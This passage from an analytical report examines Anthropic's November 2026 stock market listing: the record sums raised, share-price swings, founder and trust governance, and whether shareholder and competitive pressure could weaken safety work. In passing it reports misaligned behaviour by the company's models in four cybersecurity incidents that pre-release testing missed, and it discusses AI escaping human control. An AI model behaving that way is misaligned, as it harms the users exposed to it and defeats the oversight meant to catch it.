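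Investors could also sell their shares. A falling share price would make it harder to keep employees who are partly paid in stock, and more expensive to raise capital by selling new shares. According to Mills, some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A long delay could therefore become very expensive, and the founders might give in to the financial pressure even though nobody could outvote them.

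Outside shareholders would be just as powerless if they thought the founders were releasing a dangerous model too soon. The trust is better placed to intervene because it elects a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and judged that it serves good governance rather than AI safety. The trust would gain control once enough of the founders had left. Until then, the main protection against a reckless release would be the founders' own judgment.

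## November 2026: the listing and the argument over shareholder pressure

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on the evening of November 18, just over three weeks after publishing its prospectus. They began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the price was above the company's expected range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

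### The money raised

The sale of 980 million shares came to $81.3 billion, more than the record $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Many reports used the $81.3 billion figure, which excludes another 147 million shares that the underwriters had an option to buy at the same price. They exercised the option in full, and on November 20 Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had raised $93.5 billion, of which about $2 billion went to selling shareholders.

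Seven technology companies also bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the IPO price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. Zinner (2026) noted in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Several of them supply Anthropic, so some of their money will come back to them as payment for computing. Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment, offers it loans to help pay for that equipment, and has now bought about $1 billion of its stock. Google put in about $10 billion, but its purchase cut the further financing it had conditionally offered from $20 billion to $10 billion, so much of its contribution replaced money Anthropic might have received anyway.

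These sums can't be compared with an official target from June, because Anthropic had not yet chosen a price or a number of shares. In late May private investors had put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The IPO price valued the company about 55% higher, and the two November sales raised almost twice as much money. In August bankers had talked of raising more than $100 billion, a total the company reached only if the private sale is included. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). That implied the valuation of about $2 trillion that some backers had hoped for, but the shares fell back before the close.

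The shares closed their first day at just over $97, up 17%, while the main US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On November 24 they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the $83 offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). One analyst called this "the real price discovery", while the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported that the cause was unclear, so the fall is not evidence that investors had begun to worry about safety.

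On December 4 the shares rose 11% to close at $91.88, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.7 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). Even the November 24 low implied a value of nearly $1.4 trillion, although Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* in late November that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion.

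### The Axios forecast and the calendar

In September, sources had told Primack of Axios that Anthropic was still likely to go public in 2026, and it did so six weeks before the end of the year. Primack had also thought that only a collapse in AI shares could change the company's plans, and the listing went ahead in a weak market.

Other dates slipped. On September 2 Axios wrote that the public prospectus could appear "as soon as next week". It appeared on October 26, about seven weeks after the earliest date Axios had given. Bloomberg's sources had expected the filing even sooner, by the end of August. Most forecasts since June had put the listing in October, but that became impossible when no prospectus had appeared by the middle of the month, because the 15-day wait before the road show would have run into November.

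The safety uproar cannot explain the first part of the delay. Reuters reported on September 4, four days before Coxon resigned, that the launch was shifting towards mid-October.

It is unclear why the launch then moved by another month. The SEC's staff may have asked for more revisions, or the banks may have wanted a calmer market after technology shares fell on October 16. The uproar could also have contributed, for instance if lawyers had to rewrite the risk factors after Amodei's essay, but no source has said so. The SEC's letters to Anthropic should show how many rounds the review took and what the staff asked about. The SEC usually publishes such letters no earlier than 20 business days after declaring a registration effective, so they could appear in mid-December at the earliest.

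Primack's sources were therefore right about the year. His headline claim that the uproar would not slow the IPO is harder to judge, because the IPO came later than expected and the reason for the last month of delay is unknown.

### Amodei's promise at the opening bell

Before ringing the ceremonial bell on November 19, Dario Amodei said that AI would turn out very differently depending on whether people paid little attention to safety or were obsessed with it, and that Anthropic had been obsessed with it from the start. NPR also reported a promise that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. Amodei added that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure."

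The new promise went further than his September essay, which made any limit on speed depend on other companies accepting it too. Taken literally, the promise would have Anthropic hold back a model it had doubts about even if OpenAI released a competing one. But Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

But Amodei did not say how much confidence the company would need or who would judge whether it had enough. Anthropic was also less confident in its prospectus than Amodei was in his speech. In a passage that NPR quoted, it warned that there could be "no assurance" that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict. American courts usually treat promises as general as Amodei's as sales talk, so shareholders and members of the public could not easily hold him to his.

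### Whether public shareholders will erode safety

On the day of the listing, Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, argued that Anthropic would now answer "first and foremost" to its shareholders. That is wrong as a description of the law, because the directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh its public purpose. But the worry behind it doesn't depend on the law. It rests on three premises:

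1. Investors expect growth.
2. Safety work can delay growth.
3. Managers respond to investors.

If all three are true, Anthropic will sometimes take less care than it would have taken without public shareholders.

Investors expect growth. At $83 a share, they paid about 22 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate, which makes sense only if revenue rises a great deal. The company will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). On November 2, Fortune reported that growth had slowed and costs had jumped in the third quarter. Revenue rose by nearly half that quarter, after more than doubling in the second.

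Anthropic answers that its prospectus warned buyers that its structure might cost them money. Axios had predicted in June that some investors would pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose, and those who disliked it could stay away altogether. The warning should discourage lawsuits and leave Anthropic with somewhat more patient owners, but they will still care about growth. Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and few of them will have read the 335-page prospectus. The suppliers that bought shares privately have another reason to want fast growth, because a slower Anthropic would buy fewer chips, but their shares carry almost no votes.

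Whether safety work delays growth depends on the kind of work. Legal experts told NPR that holding back a risky model, for example, could lower the share price. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and the company had told investors that capability and safety reinforce each other. Its record so far supports the spokesperson's claim, since it has grown faster than almost any company in history while spending heavily on safety research.

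However, the critics need only show that the two goals conflict occasionally, and Anthropic supplied examples when it paused some training work in April and again after the July incidents. A company that wants to avoid such delays can shorten its tests and let users discover the remaining faults. The New Republic made roughly that accusation in the title of an article, "Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects". Anthropic's findings lend the title some support, because even while the company was private, its checks before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as the behaviour in its four cybersecurity incidents.

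Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so the disagreement is over whether managers will respond to investors anyway. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, Olson (2026) made the opposite complaint to Tangermann's, that the company wanted Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. Olson is right about investors' formal powers, so if shareholders do erode safety, they will have to do it through the share price.

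Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if Anthropic puts safety ahead of profit, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company to change course. He also warned that in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests, the founders and employees could join forces against the Long-Term Benefit Trust and "neutralize their control rights". NPR reported that dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' own votes count towards that majority, their agreement would be enough.

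The founders and employees also have far more at stake than most outside investors. Each of the seven co-founders owns shares worth more than $20 billion and would lose around $7 billion if the share price fell by a third. The company's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, though the shares are surely spread unevenly. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expected this wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

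This version of the argument is stronger than Tangermann's because it only requires the founders to care about their own money, not to give in to anybody. It also depends less on the IPO, since the founders and staff already owned most of these shares while Anthropic was private, and a failed model would have hurt their value then too. The listing mainly made changes in that value visible every day and the shares easier to sell. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Selling gives them some security whatever happens to the share price, which could make it easier to support a costly delay or to resign in protest. By Coxon's account of his starting date, he would have had vested shares by then if he had stayed.

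*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the best-known case of such pressure. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The case shows that people with a financial stake in a lab can defeat a board that has full legal authority to dismiss its chief executive. But OpenAI had no public shareholders, so this can happen without a stock market listing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and his co-founders are themselves promising restraint, so investors would have to persuade them rather than rally behind them.

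Amodei responded to the whole argument by saying that the IPO "puts the company in a stronger financial position" and so strengthens its resolve. The figures support this, at least for the next few years. Anthropic keeps the money it has already raised even if its share price falls. Including the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus, the company had about $250 billion. Its commitments of $895 billion, spread evenly over two decades, would come to about $45 billion a year, so it could pay them for more than five years without any revenue. The payments may well be larger in the early years, and Anthropic has other costs. Even so, it can withstand investors' disappointment for a while, more easily than it could in the spring, when it was still raising money to pay for computing.

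Some critics doubted that anyone inside the company would stop a dangerous release, with or without shareholders. Tangermann relayed interviews from The Verge in which Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that the trustees had no authority over daily decisions. A former Anthropic employee said the trust had no "meaningful power". Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said that the trust and the founders hold the real power, so others can only decide whether to trust them to weigh society's interests fairly. Lipton's point best fits the structure described in the prospectus, because the founders' votes protect them from cautious shareholders as well as impatient ones.

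Competition could erode safety even if every shareholder were patient. Anthropic dropped its central safety pledge in February, when it was still private, and Jared Kaplan gave its rivals as the reason. In the week of the listing, Altman told a New York Times conference that the labs were in a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called this a bad thing. Investors may add to the pressure by punishing a lab that falls behind. But if Anthropic cuts its testing short in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether it did so because of its shareholders or because of OpenAI.

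By December 4 the shares had traded for only 11 days, too few to settle the argument. As a listed company, Anthropic had not yet reported quarterly results or faced the test Sharma had in mind, a missed revenue target.

### Divisions among staff and former allies

A few hours before trading began, Daniela Amodei joked from the stage at Nasdaq that some people might call Anthropic weird, and stressed its "safety-first" culture. The same day, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon, who had left Anthropic and was now campaigning publicly against it, spoke to the crowd. He had addressed his September appeal mainly to researchers at the labs.

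Nolan described the protest in a November 28 article about Anthropic's weakening ties with the AI safety movement. Most of the company's early employees had come from that movement. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Its followers came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. Safety researchers and policy experts outside Anthropic were among its closest allies for most of its history, but some prominent ones broke with it in the months before the IPO.

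Steven Adler used to research safety at OpenAI and later helped found Guidelight AI Standards, which writes safety benchmarks for the industry. He told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew considered it the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". He did not say how many, and people who fear Anthropic may be more likely to talk to him. The charge could also be true even if Anthropic is the most careful lab. If AI escapes human control, it will probably do so first at the company furthest ahead, and METR had just estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Someone who believes this will be more alarmed by Anthropic's success than by any carelessness, and better safety practices alone will not reassure them.

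The split came partly from the IPO and partly from a draft AI bill written by Anthropic, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. State laws were then the main binding rules on frontier labs in the United States, so safety campaigners had reason to feel betrayed whether or not Anthropic sold shares. Mowshowitz did not break with the company completely. He thought its safety culture was relatively strong but inadequate, and wrote that a lab can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

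Nolan also reported, citing three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Five mostly anonymous sources can't show how common that view is, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. But the account is plausible, since a company that hires thousands of people in a few years cannot hire only those who already worry about AI. Current employees had publicly backed Coxon in September, so the older culture had not disappeared.

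In August, Fortune's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic was already worried about attracting people who cared more about money than its mission, and that it was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question might put off a few people who hadn't considered that possibility, but candidates drawn by the IPO could easily guess the right answer.
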